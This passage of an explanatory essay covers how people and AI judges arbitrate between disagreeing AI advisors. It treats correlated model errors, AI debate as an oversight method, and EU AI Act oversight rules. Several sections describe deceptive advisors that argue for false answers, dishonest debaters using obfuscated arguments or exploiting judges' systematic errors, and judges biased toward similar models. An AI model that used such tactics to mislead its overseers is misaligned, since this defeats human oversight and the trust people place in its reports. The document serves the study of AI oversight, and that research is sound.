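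Gating works only if some feature of the case indicates which model will be right. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested this with 15 language models on questions about maths, science and general knowledge. The best model was right 92.3% of the time, and at least one of the 15 was right 96.7% of the time, so a perfect router could have gained 4.4 percentage points over always using the best model. A router trained on the wording of the questions gained about half a point, which could be luck, and two more sophisticated routers did worse than always using the best model. Chen also gave GPT-5-mini a description of each model's strengths and asked it to choose, and it picked the best overall model every time.

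These questions were easy for the best models, which left little to gain. On a harder test, the best model scored 12 points below perfect routing, but routing still did worse than always using the best model. Knowing that one chatbot is "good at maths" and another "good at law" may be too coarse to help an arbitrator predict when the best system will make a mistake.

### Why track records aren't enough

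Fixed weights have a different weakness. If three advisors answer yes-or-no questions and each is right 60% of the time, the accuracy of their majority vote depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions.

| How the errors fall | Each advisor right | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| All three are right in 40% of cases, and only one (they take turns) in the rest | 60% | 40% |
| The errors are independent | 60% | 64.8% |
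| Two are right (they take turns) in 90% of cases, and none in the rest | 60% | 90% |

Someone who knew only the three track records couldn't tell these panels apart, although voting is harmful in one and excellent in another.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, discuss this problem for a person working with one AI. They cite a theorem as showing that a rule based only on the two partners' overall accuracy generally can't beat the better partner. The theorem, from Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, is about rules that use more information than that. Each advisor gives a perfectly calibrated probability, and the rule turns these probabilities into a yes or a no. Peng and colleagues proved that unless the rule essentially always follows the same advisor, in some situations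 it is less accurate than the worst advisor. This applies to majority voting, averaging the probabilities and following whoever is most confident.

Averages and votes often do well in practice. The theorem shows only that good calibration doesn't guarantee this. A calibrated advisor who says 95% is right in 95% of all such cases, but it may be right much less often in the few where other advisors contradict it. The only exception is complete certainty, because a calibrated advisor who says 100% is never wrong. Peng and colleagues therefore suggest letting one party make the decisions and the other override only obvious errors, which is close to Meehl's view of the broken leg.

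Otherwise, an overseer can rely on a combination of advisors only if the advisors' errors are independent or someone has learned from past cases how the advisors behave together. This is compatible with Campagner and colleagues' conclusion that a person and an AI together can outperform either alone when either can identify and correct the other's mistakes case by case, which a fixed weight can't do.

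### An AI judge or a vote?

An *AI judge*, a language model that reads the rival answers and picks one, can consider the reasoning behind each answer, which a vote ignores. But the AI supervisors that read ten forecasts mostly did worse than the plain average, and judges have also had mixed results on questions with definite answers.

In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered 1,754 questions and then debated them for two rounds. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those. The researchers asked a larger model, GPT-4o, to read each debate and decide whether to overrule the majority, and they also trained a simple classifier to make that decision.

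| Who settled the splits | Wrong majorities overruled (of 175) | Right majorities overruled (of 511) | Change in overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |
| The trained classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| A perfect arbiter | 175 | 0 | +10.0 points |

Right majorities outnumbered wrong ones by about three to one, so a judge had to be three times as likely to overrule a wrong majority as a right one to do as well as always following the majority. GPT-4o was only about twice as likely, overruling 40% of wrong majorities and 18% of right ones. It could distinguish them somewhat, but it overruled majorities far too often given its limited ability to tell which were wrong.

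The classifier couldn't answer the questions itself. It used features of the debate, such as who changed position, whether the minority kept bringing new arguments, and how often the models endorsed one another's reasoning. Some of its information came from GPT-4o's ratings of the arguments, but it still gained 1.4 points without them. This is some evidence that an arbiter can improve on a vote without domain expertise. The gain is small, though, and probably overstated, because He and colleagues tuned the classifier's threshold separately for each set of questions. With one threshold for every set, it gained 1.1 points. It did best on school maths, where all 11 of its interventions were correct, perhaps because an arithmetic error is easy to expose in a debate. On common-sense questions, it was right three times and wrong twice.

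How a judge reads the answers also matters. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of settling disagreements, using small open models. One judge read the complete answers, another model solved the problem from scratch, and a third looked for the step where the answers diverged and compared only what came next. The table gives the results on school maths problems.

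| Method | Correct when the majority was right | Correct when only a minority was right |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% |
| Reading the complete answers | 90% | 7% |
| Solving the problem again | 77% | 35% |
| Comparing the answers where they diverge | 97% | 65% |

In one example, the comparison showed that one answer had mixed up quantities for different pizza sizes and another had counted a guest, Kate, who wasn't in the problem. A careful reader can catch such errors without being able to do the whole calculation, which fits Levy's concession that judging can take less expertise than solving. However, the researchers had also trained the third model on examples of right and wrong turns, so its lead may not come entirely from the method. Over a wider set of problems, the judge that read complete answers was about as accurate as a vote.

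Other judges have clearly beaten the majority vote. In *RTLC* (2026), a model that criticised several of its own answers disagreed with their majority on 24 items and was right on 18. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) combined the number of votes for each answer with a judge's ranking of the reasoning behind it. This raised accuracy from 63.8% to about 70.9%, mainly by selecting correct answers that had fewer votes than a wrong one. In both studies, the competing answers came from repeated attempts by one model, so the results may not carry over to a panel of different advisors.

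Ji and colleagues also found that the judge did worst on questions where very few of a model's attempts were correct, which is where a vote is most likely to fail. On those questions, it ranked correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. The pattern held when every set contained two correct answers and six wrong ones, so the scarcity of correct answers doesn't fully explain it. Questions that a model usually gets wrong also tend to produce wrong answers that look convincing.

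Discussion between the advisors didn't solve this either. On medical questions, letting five agents review one another's answers raised accuracy by only about one percentage point over a simple vote. When the most common first answer was wrong and a minority had the right one, the group still chose the common wrong answer 73% of the time.

A judge may also favour advisors that resemble it. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked a large Qwen model to mark other models' answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models that made mistakes similar to the judge's got higher marks than their accuracy warranted.

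### How often models make the same mistake

Two accurate models will often agree just because both are right, so researchers who want to measure shared errors have to allow for that. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both are right in 81% of cases and both are wrong in 1%, which makes 82% by chance. A standard measure asks how much of the remaining room the extra overlap fills:

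(observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

If the two models were both right or both wrong in 91% of cases, the result would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18 = 0.5. Independent models would score 0, and models that always succeed and fail together would score 1. Goel and colleagues refined this measure to account for which wrong answer each model favours and how strongly. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

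In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company overlapped more, as did pairs of accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

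Newer models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models decide which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err on the same cases. Using advisors from different companies offered little protection, since the companies' best models shared about as many errors as different versions of Google's Gemini did.

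A formula converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent advisors. For *n* advisors whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

equivalent number = *n* ÷ [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]

Hossain and colleagues' main panel of ten smaller models had an average correlation of 0.21, making it equivalent to about 3.5 independent models. For an average correlation *r*, the equivalent number can never exceed 1 ÷ *r*, however large the panel. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors in different models' numerical estimates correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones, and a million would have been equivalent to about 1.7.

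The equivalent number measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not its accuracy. By this formula, GPT, Claude and Grok together were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, while a mixed panel of 11 stronger and weaker models was equivalent to 3.8. Yet on the same comparisons, the majority vote of the three was more accurate (93.3% against 91.5%). On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%). Adding weaker advisors because they make different mistakes can therefore raise or lower accuracy, and an organisation has to test which.

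Forecasting errors seem to overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecast is wrong in the same direction when an unlikely event happens.

Some errors that models appear to share are actually errors in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. It examined the few on which almost all of them chose the same answer, and in those the test was at fault. An arbiter who finds every advisor contradicting a reference answer should consider that the reference may be wrong.

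Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole panel fails. On one set of maths problems, all 67 models that Chen tested failed together 5.2% of the time, more than twice as often as their pairwise correlations implied. The figure rests on only 17 problems, but with any panel, a vote, router or judge that picks one of the advisors' answers will be wrong whenever all of them are wrong.

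### When the errors come without any dissent

In the earlier example, three advisors are each right 80% of the time. Suppose all three are wrong together in 10% of cases, for example because they have all read the same outdated guideline, and their errors are otherwise independent. To keep an overall accuracy of 80%, each must be right in 0.8 ÷ 0.9 = 88.9% of the remaining cases.

| | Fully independent errors | All fail together in 10% of cases |
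|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 63.2% |
| Split, majority right | 38.4% | 23.7% |
| Split, majority wrong | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10.1% |
| **Majority right overall** | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| **Unanimous answers right** | 98.5% | 86.2% |
| **Majority right in splits** | 80.0% | 88.9% |

The shared failure lowers the majority's accuracy by less than three points, so an organisation that tracked only the final answers might not notice it. With independent advisors, more than nine in ten of the majority's mistakes happen in splits, where an arbiter can catch them. With the shared failure, more than three-quarters of the mistakes are unanimous, so an arbiter called in only for splits never sees them. Even a perfect arbiter would then raise overall accuracy only from 86.9% to 89.9%, compared with 89.6% to 99.2% when the advisors are independent.

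The majority vote is also harder for the arbiter to beat on the remaining splits. The advisors disagree only when the common failure hasn't happened, so the majority is right in 88.9% of splits, compared with 80% if the advisors were independent. An arbiter who settles 85% of splits correctly would do better than the vote with independent advisors, but worse than the vote with this panel.

The example isn't extreme, since its advisors' errors have a correlation of 0.44, lower than the 0.56 for GPT, Claude and Grok. In real panels, however, a shared misconception may mislead two of three advisors, and hard questions produce splits as well as unanimous errors, so a split is usually still a worse sign than agreement. But many errors occur where no arbiter can help. In He and colleagues' debates, the majority was wrong on 25.7% of questions, and on 15.7% even a perfect arbiter would have had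 no correct answer to choose.

### What people make of a panel's votes

A person looking at a panel sees only the votes, and a unanimous panel looks the same whether all its members are right or all are wrong. Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment shows how strongly people respond to the count. In its main part, 260 people in Japan each predicted either someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. The advisors were simple statistical models called decision trees, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

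Three advisors were better than one in two of the tasks. Average accuracy rose from 70.6% to 73.7% for income, and median accuracy from 64% to 68% for dating. The difference for reoffending was not significant. Five advisors were not significantly better than one in any task.

With five advisors, people's willingness to switch to the majority's answer depended heavily on the size of the majority. The table compares this willingness with how often the majority would be right if the advisors were independent and each 70% accurate.

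| Vote | Majority right, if independent | Switched: income | Switched: reoffending | Switched: dating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 98.6% | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| 4–1 | 92.7% | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| 3–2 | 70.0% | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A single dissenter made people much less likely to conform in the reoffending and dating tasks. Tsuchiya and Baba see this as a useful way to limit overreliance, and people's final answers were still more accurate than their first ones after a 4–1 vote. But people who conform less don't necessarily judge better. In the reoffending task, people who had initially disagreed with the majority ended up right 67% of the time when the panel was unanimous and 37% of the time when one advisor dissented. The cases with a dissenter were probably harder, but if the advisors were independent, one dissenter would be a weak reason to reject the other four.

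After a 3–2 vote, people's accuracy didn't improve, and they became less confident in the income and reoffending tasks. The researchers attribute the lack of improvement to confusion and too much information. One participant wrote of a smaller panel, "Sometimes the three AIs disagreed, and it confused me."

Five advisors may have added nothing simply because the extra ones gave people more text to read but little new evidence. Even if the advisors' errors were independent, a 3–2 vote would be no stronger evidence than a 2–1 vote, because opposing votes cancel. And their errors were probably not independent, since all the trees in a task had learned from the same 500 cases. The experiment doesn't show how much of the result comes from people being confused and how much from the advisors being redundant.

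The participants also had no way to find out how much the advisors' errors overlapped, so they couldn't know whether to trust five matching answers as much as five independent opinions or only as much as one and a half.

### What an arbiter needs to know about the advisors

An arbiter therefore needs the advisors' joint record as well as their individual scores. The most useful figure is how often they have been wrong when they all agreed, because it determines whether the arbiter can safely step in only when they disagree. An arbiter can get a rough estimate quickly. In the worked example, checking 100 unanimous answers would turn up about 14 mistakes on average, compared with one or two if the advisors' errors were independent.

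Unusually few disagreements can be a warning sign of shared errors even before anyone checks the answers. Three independent advisors who are each right 80% of the time should split in 48% of cases, but the panel with the shared failure splits in only 27%. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortfall a "dissent deficit". A mixture of easy and hard questions also reduces splits, so a deficit doesn't prove that the advisors share errors.

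The joint record should also show which advisors tend to fail together, so that the arbiter doesn't treat their agreement as independent confirmation. Hossain and colleagues recommend checking a small set of cases with trusted answers before choosing how to combine votes. When they tried their method for making that choice on eight outside datasets, it picked a plain majority vote every time. This suggests that knowing about shared errors will often change how much to trust a vote but not which answer to pick.

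An arbiter can use all of these figures without being able to solve the cases, although someone has to establish the right answers first. Recognising that a particular case is among the 10% that every advisor gets wrong can take domain knowledge. If the cause is an outdated guideline, the arbiter has to know that the guideline has changed. A doctor who learned from the same guideline, and so shares the advisors' mistake, will find their unanimous answer reassuring.

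## When an advisor argues for the wrong answer

The advisors in the previous sections were wrong only by mistake. An advisor can also argue for something false, even if its maker didn't intend it to. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that if the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches a model to sound truthful without necessarily being truthful.

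Persuasive falsehoods could fool overseers with either domain expertise or arbitration skill. An advisor may design an argument to get around what an expert knows. An arbiter who relies on track records may trust an advisor that gives good advice until it has something to gain from lying.

### Deception chess

The engines in freestyle chess were sometimes wrong, but they were never designed to make the player lose. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposed building chess programs that give advice, some of them designed to do exactly that. The player wouldn't know which were which. In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong tried something similar with human advisors and called it deception chess. A weak player faced a computer while three stronger players gave advice in a group chat. One advisor was honest, and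 the other two secretly wanted the player to lose.

*Deception Chess*, the organiser's account of the first game, reports that the player, Alex, beat the computer with the advisors' help. It puts Alex's rating at roughly 800 to 900, the advisors' at up to 1600 and the computer's at 1200 to 1300. By the Elo formula, an unaided player rated 850 would average about 0.09 points per game against an opponent rated 1250.

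Alex judged each recommended move by whether it would leave him better off than the alternatives, without trying to work out who was lying. He avoided anything that looked risky and took agreement among all three advisors as a strong sign that a move was good. He found this much easier than thinking of good moves himself. But when the organiser asked him afterwards who had been honest, he gave a 70% probability to Aphyer, who was one of the liars.

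Aphyer had planned to give good advice, win Alex's trust and betray him later, but the computer played so badly that the chance never came. Adam, the other liar, was less patient and suggested the move that became Alex's first big mistake. Alex remembered who had recommended it. Adam also kept proposing a king move that everyone else thought was bad. He later explained that he couldn't back down, because an honest advisor wouldn't give way to people he knew were lying.

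Other apparent clues were misleading. Adam thought an early bishop move had given him away, but an engine later rated it about as good as the move Alex chose. The honest advisor recommended giving up a pawn's position to simplify into what he thought was a winning endgame, and everyone distrusted him. He also supported a queen move, but Aphyer talked Alex out of it by making up a claim that the queen would be trapped. The claim turned out to be true, so the lie saved Alex from a serious mistake.

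In the second game, the player, Max, was new to chess and lost with advisors rated about 1900. At the decisive moment, one of the two liars urged him to capture a rook, which would let the computer take his queen. The honest advisor insisted this was a terrible blunder, but time was running out and Max captured the rook. Afterwards he said he was sure the advisor who suggested it had been lying. Once he learned that there were two liars, he also identified the other one, with 90% confidence. He may have become sure only after losing his queen.

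The difference between the games fits the case for domain expertise. Alex knew enough chess to compare the moves. With Max, the advisors could hardly discuss anything beyond the next move or two, so they argued from general principles, and the honest advisor found it harder to justify his suggestions. But Max also misunderstood chess notation and played at least one move by accident. One commenter argued that such confusion belongs in the test, because a person overseeing a far more capable AI would be confused and short of time too.

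The organiser completed only these two games. With one win and one loss, a 95% confidence interval for the chance of winning runs from about 1% to 99%, so we can't tell from the results whether players in this position usually succeed. The participants' accounts are more useful, because they show that a player can choose good moves while trusting the wrong person.

Another commenter suggested replacing the player with a simple script that uses a fairly weak engine to choose between recommendations. The script would see only the moves, so the advisors' arguments couldn't influence it. In Shoresh and Loewenstein's simulations, an engine that chose between two honest advisors did improve the team. If a script did better than a person of similar strength, that would suggest that listening to the advisors' arguments does more harm than good. The script would still depend on the engine's chess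 ability, though, and most subjects have no equivalent of a weak engine that arguments can't influence.

### Debate as a method of oversight

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed overseeing AI through *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. Developers could then train the systems to win. The proposal depends on lies being easier to refute than to defend, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

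The debaters are also supposed to reduce how much the judge has to check. One challenges a single step in the other's argument, then a single part of that step, until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for the judge to settle. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves mathematically that a judge can in principle decide such a debate by inspecting very little of what the debaters wrote.

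Michael and colleagues tested a looser version with people in every role. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. The questions were about science fiction stories that only the debaters had read. Debaters could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and chose whether to continue.

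For comparison, some judges questioned a single advisor, called a *consultant*, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. When GPT-4 played the debaters and the consultant, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, so debate had no advantage. GPT-4 made poor use of the stories and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers.

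A few months later, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a consultant and 60% with no help. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate because persuasiveness helped the side with the right answer more.

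The judges in both experiments didn't have all the information the debaters had, but anyone could understand the relevant passage once they saw it. In Goldman's terms, a quotation turned a claim the judge couldn't check into one they could. That makes the task easier than choosing between two surgeons, whose evidence the judge might not understand even after seeing it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a different story.

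### Questions that a quotation can't settle

Two newer experiments used scientific claims about which people already had opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of whom accepted mainstream views about COVID-19 and half sceptical of them. Participants judged whether claims were true, for example that homemade masks block fewer airborne particles than surgical ones. The GPT-4o debaters could cite sources.

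Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few laypeople know about. One was mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. The researchers chose participants so that about half started with a false belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, writing up to 100 words per turn.

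| Experiment | Accuracy without help | After a single advisor | After a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | about 50%, by design | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% to 63% | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% to 51% | 49% | 58% |

Debate beat a single advisor in every experiment, but in the newest one people scored only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing. The experiments differ in too many ways to attribute this result to the subject matter alone. For example, the earlier judges were experienced debaters or people the researchers had trained and selected, and they saw longer arguments. Still, the results are consistent with debate working best when the decisive evidence is easy to recognise.

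In Rahman and colleagues' study, a single consultant who disagreed with someone's first answer persuaded them to switch 75% of the time when the consultant was right and 51% of the time when the consultant was wrong. Those rates give a *d*′ of about 0.65, which is higher than the 0.43 in Berger and colleagues' analysis, but people still gave up about half of their correct answers when the consultant argued against them.

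Holding mainstream views did not protect people from wrong consultants, who talked them out of 61% of their correct answers, compared with 39% for the sceptics. Someone can believe that masks work without knowing enough to defend a particular claim about cloth masks. In debates, where another advisor defended the correct answer, people with mainstream views abandoned only 13% of their correct answers.

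Debate helped less when people were confident in their wrong answer. Among those who started with a wrong answer, 62% of the least confident corrected it after a debate, but only 33% of the most confident did.

Debate did not reliably make AI judges more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Most of the other models showed no clear change when the researchers hadn't given them a belief beforehand, and one small open model became much less accurate.

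### How much the judge matters

The story experiments isolate arbitration skill unusually well. Michael and colleagues' judges knew nothing about the stories, so on their own they were right about 50% of the time. If some judges were consistently better than others at choosing between the debaters, knowledge of the stories couldn't be the reason.

Some judges seemed better than others. The top two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and the top half were right at least 90% of the time. Luck explains part of this, since there were only about eight debates per participant. A judge who is right 84% of the time in the long run has a one-in-four chance of getting eight in a row right.

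Michael and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to estimate how much judges differ after allowing for luck. The table shows these estimates converted to percentages. About two-thirds of judges should fall between the two figures in each row.

| Who advised the judge | Weaker judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two human debaters | 79% | 90% |
| One human consultant | 60% | 86% |
| Two AI debaters | 60% | 90% |
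| One AI consultant | 52% | 97% |

These figures are rough, because each row is based on at most about 155 sessions. But Khan and colleagues also found that judges differed less in debates than in consultancies, and that the extra variation in consultancies came from sessions where the consultant argued for the wrong answer. In a debate, a capable opponent exposes much of the lie for the judge. In a consultancy, the judge has to find it alone, and some people are much better at that than others.

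This is evidence for a skill that solo accuracy doesn't measure. The skill might be partly careful reading, which would help more with stories than with scans. Neither experiment tested whether good judges were also good at judging other subjects.

Michael and colleagues' participants discussed what worked. With a consultant, they learned to ask for more of a passage already quoted, to request quotations from parts of the story the consultant had avoided, and to suggest the opposite interpretation and see what evidence the consultant gave. With GPT-4, asking for a summary of the whole story sometimes revealed the right answer. None of these tactics requires knowledge of the subject. But the participants arrived at them by reviewing cases that had gone wrong, so nobody knows how much they helped.

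Checking quotations was probably the most important habit. In a survey of Khan and colleagues' judges, 13 of the 16 who replied said they relied mostly on quotes. AI judges were more accurate when they saw only the quotations than when they also saw the debaters' arguments, because the debater with the wrong answer had more room to mislead them in prose. Asking questions mattered less, since Khan and colleagues' human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they just read a transcript.

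Many of the judges' mistakes had little to do with expertise. Of the human debates that judges got wrong in Michael and colleagues' study, 38% involved a judge overlooking a clear argument and 33% involved a judge stopping too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing sides. A rule requiring another round whenever the judge changes their mind could prevent judges from stopping too soon. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, which a more skilled judge could not fix.

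It is still unclear whether practice makes people better judges. Michael and colleagues told judges the right answer after every debate but didn't measure whether they improved. Khan and colleagues withheld feedback after the initial training, and Carro and colleagues' participants each judged a single debate.

Combining several judges' decisions had a clearer effect. When Khan and colleagues pooled up to six people's answers and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy in debates rose from 88% to between 95% and 98%. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of groups that voted this way rose from 46% before the debate to 65% after it. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. An organisation with several ordinary judges may therefore gain more from having them vote than from searching for one exceptional judge.

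Judges' confidence can also show which cases need review. Keeping only the decisions made with at least 75% confidence would have left Khan and colleagues with 65% of the questions and 94% accuracy. The same threshold raised accuracy in Carro and colleagues' debates from 61% to 74%, so confident judges there were still wrong about a quarter of the time.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate assumes that an honest debater can point to the mistake in a false argument. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe experiments, mainly on physics questions with surprising answers, in which honest debaters often could not do this. A dishonest debater could often make an argument so long and complicated that its fatal error was very hard to find. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines the problem as a false argument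 whose flaw neither debater could find with a feasible amount of computation, so the dishonest debater may not know where the flaw is either.

Suppose a dishonest debater presents an argument with 50 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater knows the conclusion is false but can't tell which step fails. Challenging a step at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. The other 98% of the time, the judge checks a sound step and sides with the dishonest debater. The judge could instead reject any argument that the other debater says contains a mistake somewhere. But then a dishonest debater could defeat any long argument, even a correct one, by making the same claim.

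This may restore the need for domain expertise. If two powerful AI systems can't find the flaw in an argument, a human expert probably can't either, but the expert may know for other reasons that the conclusion is false. For example, a physicist can reject a 50-step argument for a machine that produces more energy than it uses without checking any of the steps. Berger and colleagues' tie-breakers needed the same ability, which is to answer the question without the advisor. This ability doesn't help with questions that no human expert can answer.

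A judge without that knowledge can still avoid being confidently wrong by keeping their confidence near 50% when a debate is too confusing to follow. Michael and colleagues recommend this, but their judges found it hard. Even in human debates, when judges were at least 95% confident, they were right only 88% of the time. The researchers didn't find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their own debates, perhaps because a short quotation could settle most of the debates.

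A judge can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides a collection of solutions with marked errors, partly to address this problem. The paper argues that there is less reason to expect the oversight method to work on new questions if nobody knows whether the judge found the actual mistake. It adds that checking an AI's solution is often difficult even for experts in the field.

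The main proposed remedy, from *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), changes who has to find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks an argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability instead of having to say which one is false. The prover must then show that one of those probabilities is wrong. If neither can find a flaw, the estimator wins, so the prover gains nothing by making an argument too complicated for anyone to check.

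This works only if the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny differences in the probabilities, a condition called *stability*. Suppose an argument's conclusion holds only if 50 independent claims are all true. If each claim has a 98% chance of being true, the conclusion has a 36% chance (0.98^50). At 99.9% each, it has a 95% chance. Hardly anyone could tell a 98% claim from a 99.9% one, yet the verdict depends on the difference. An argument supported by several separate lines of evidence is usually more stable, because a small error in one of them affects the conclusion less.

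*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proposes another set of rules, with worst-case guarantees. The rules are meant to ensure that a debater has a best strategy whatever the opponent does, which is a stronger result than the prover-estimator method is meant to give.

Even with better rules, a judge still has to answer the small question left at the end. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work by Voudouris and colleagues showing that if judges make systematic mistakes, a dishonest debater could learn to exploit those mistakes and win. A jury whose members make different mistakes might be harder to exploit. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges did better in debates as their general capability rose. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that in earlier tests of four kinds of oversight, including debate, success rates fell as the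 system being overseen became stronger.

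## Selecting and training overseers

Someone still has to judge a debate between AI systems, so an organisation has to choose who, just as a hospital has to choose who settles disagreements between its diagnostic tools. European Union law will soon govern part of that choice.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets special rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many of those used in medicine, hiring, credit scoring and public administration. *Article 26* of the Act requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need.

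The companion provision, in Future of Life Institute's *Article 14*, requires that overseers be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. They must also stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a system too much. For remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions to this rule for policing and border control.

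Neither article applies yet. An amending law, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The amendment also requires organisations to support their staff's "AI literacy", but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a specific level.

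The Act sets no exam or pass mark for overseers. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways of checking compliance in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). An auditor with a checklist can confirm that an overseer attended a course, but not that the overseer can spot a wrong answer. An experiment can test that ability, but it takes time and expertise, and the result may not apply elsewhere. They warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could pass as compliant.

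Two official documents go further, though neither is binding. Spain's AI agency, AESIA (2025), recommends in a guide to the Act a "forced error" mode, in which a system gives some intentionally wrong outputs during testing to see whether its future overseers notice. For example, software for an insulin pump might propose an unsuitable dose, which the doctor should reject and correct. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, asks in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) whether overseers are qualified in the subject, whether the institution periodically tests their decisions without the system, and whether it plants anomalies and records how accurately and quickly overseers respond.

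These tests cover the oversight of a single system. The EDPS checklist also calls for a documented tie-breaker process for when overseers disagree with each other or with a confident system, but that process only determines who decides. Neither document describes how to test whether someone can choose well between AI systems that disagree.

### A test that separates the two skills

An employer could build such a test from old cases with known answers. It would run the advisors on these cases, keep the ones on which they disagree, and divide those at random into two matched sets. Candidates would answer the first set alone. For the second, they would see the advisors' answers and reasoning before giving their own final answer. They would also state their confidence in each answer. Half the candidates would do the second set alone and the first with the advisors, in case one set is harder.

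Using separate sets of cases is less simple than giving candidates the same case twice, but it prevents their first answer from influencing their second. That influence appeared in Berger and colleagues' datasets among people who had already committed to an answer. Separate sets also avoid the statistical trap that Yu and colleagues found, in which an unusually poor performance when working alone makes the benefit from AI look large.

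The test produces four scores:

- *Solo accuracy* is the share of the first set that the candidate gets right.
- *Gain over the vote* is the candidate's split accuracy on the second set minus the majority's accuracy on the same cases.
- *Discrimination* is *d*′, calculated from how often the candidate overrules wrong majorities and how often they overrule right ones.
- *Calibration* compares the candidate's average confidence with their accuracy, preferably also within bands such as 70% to 80%.

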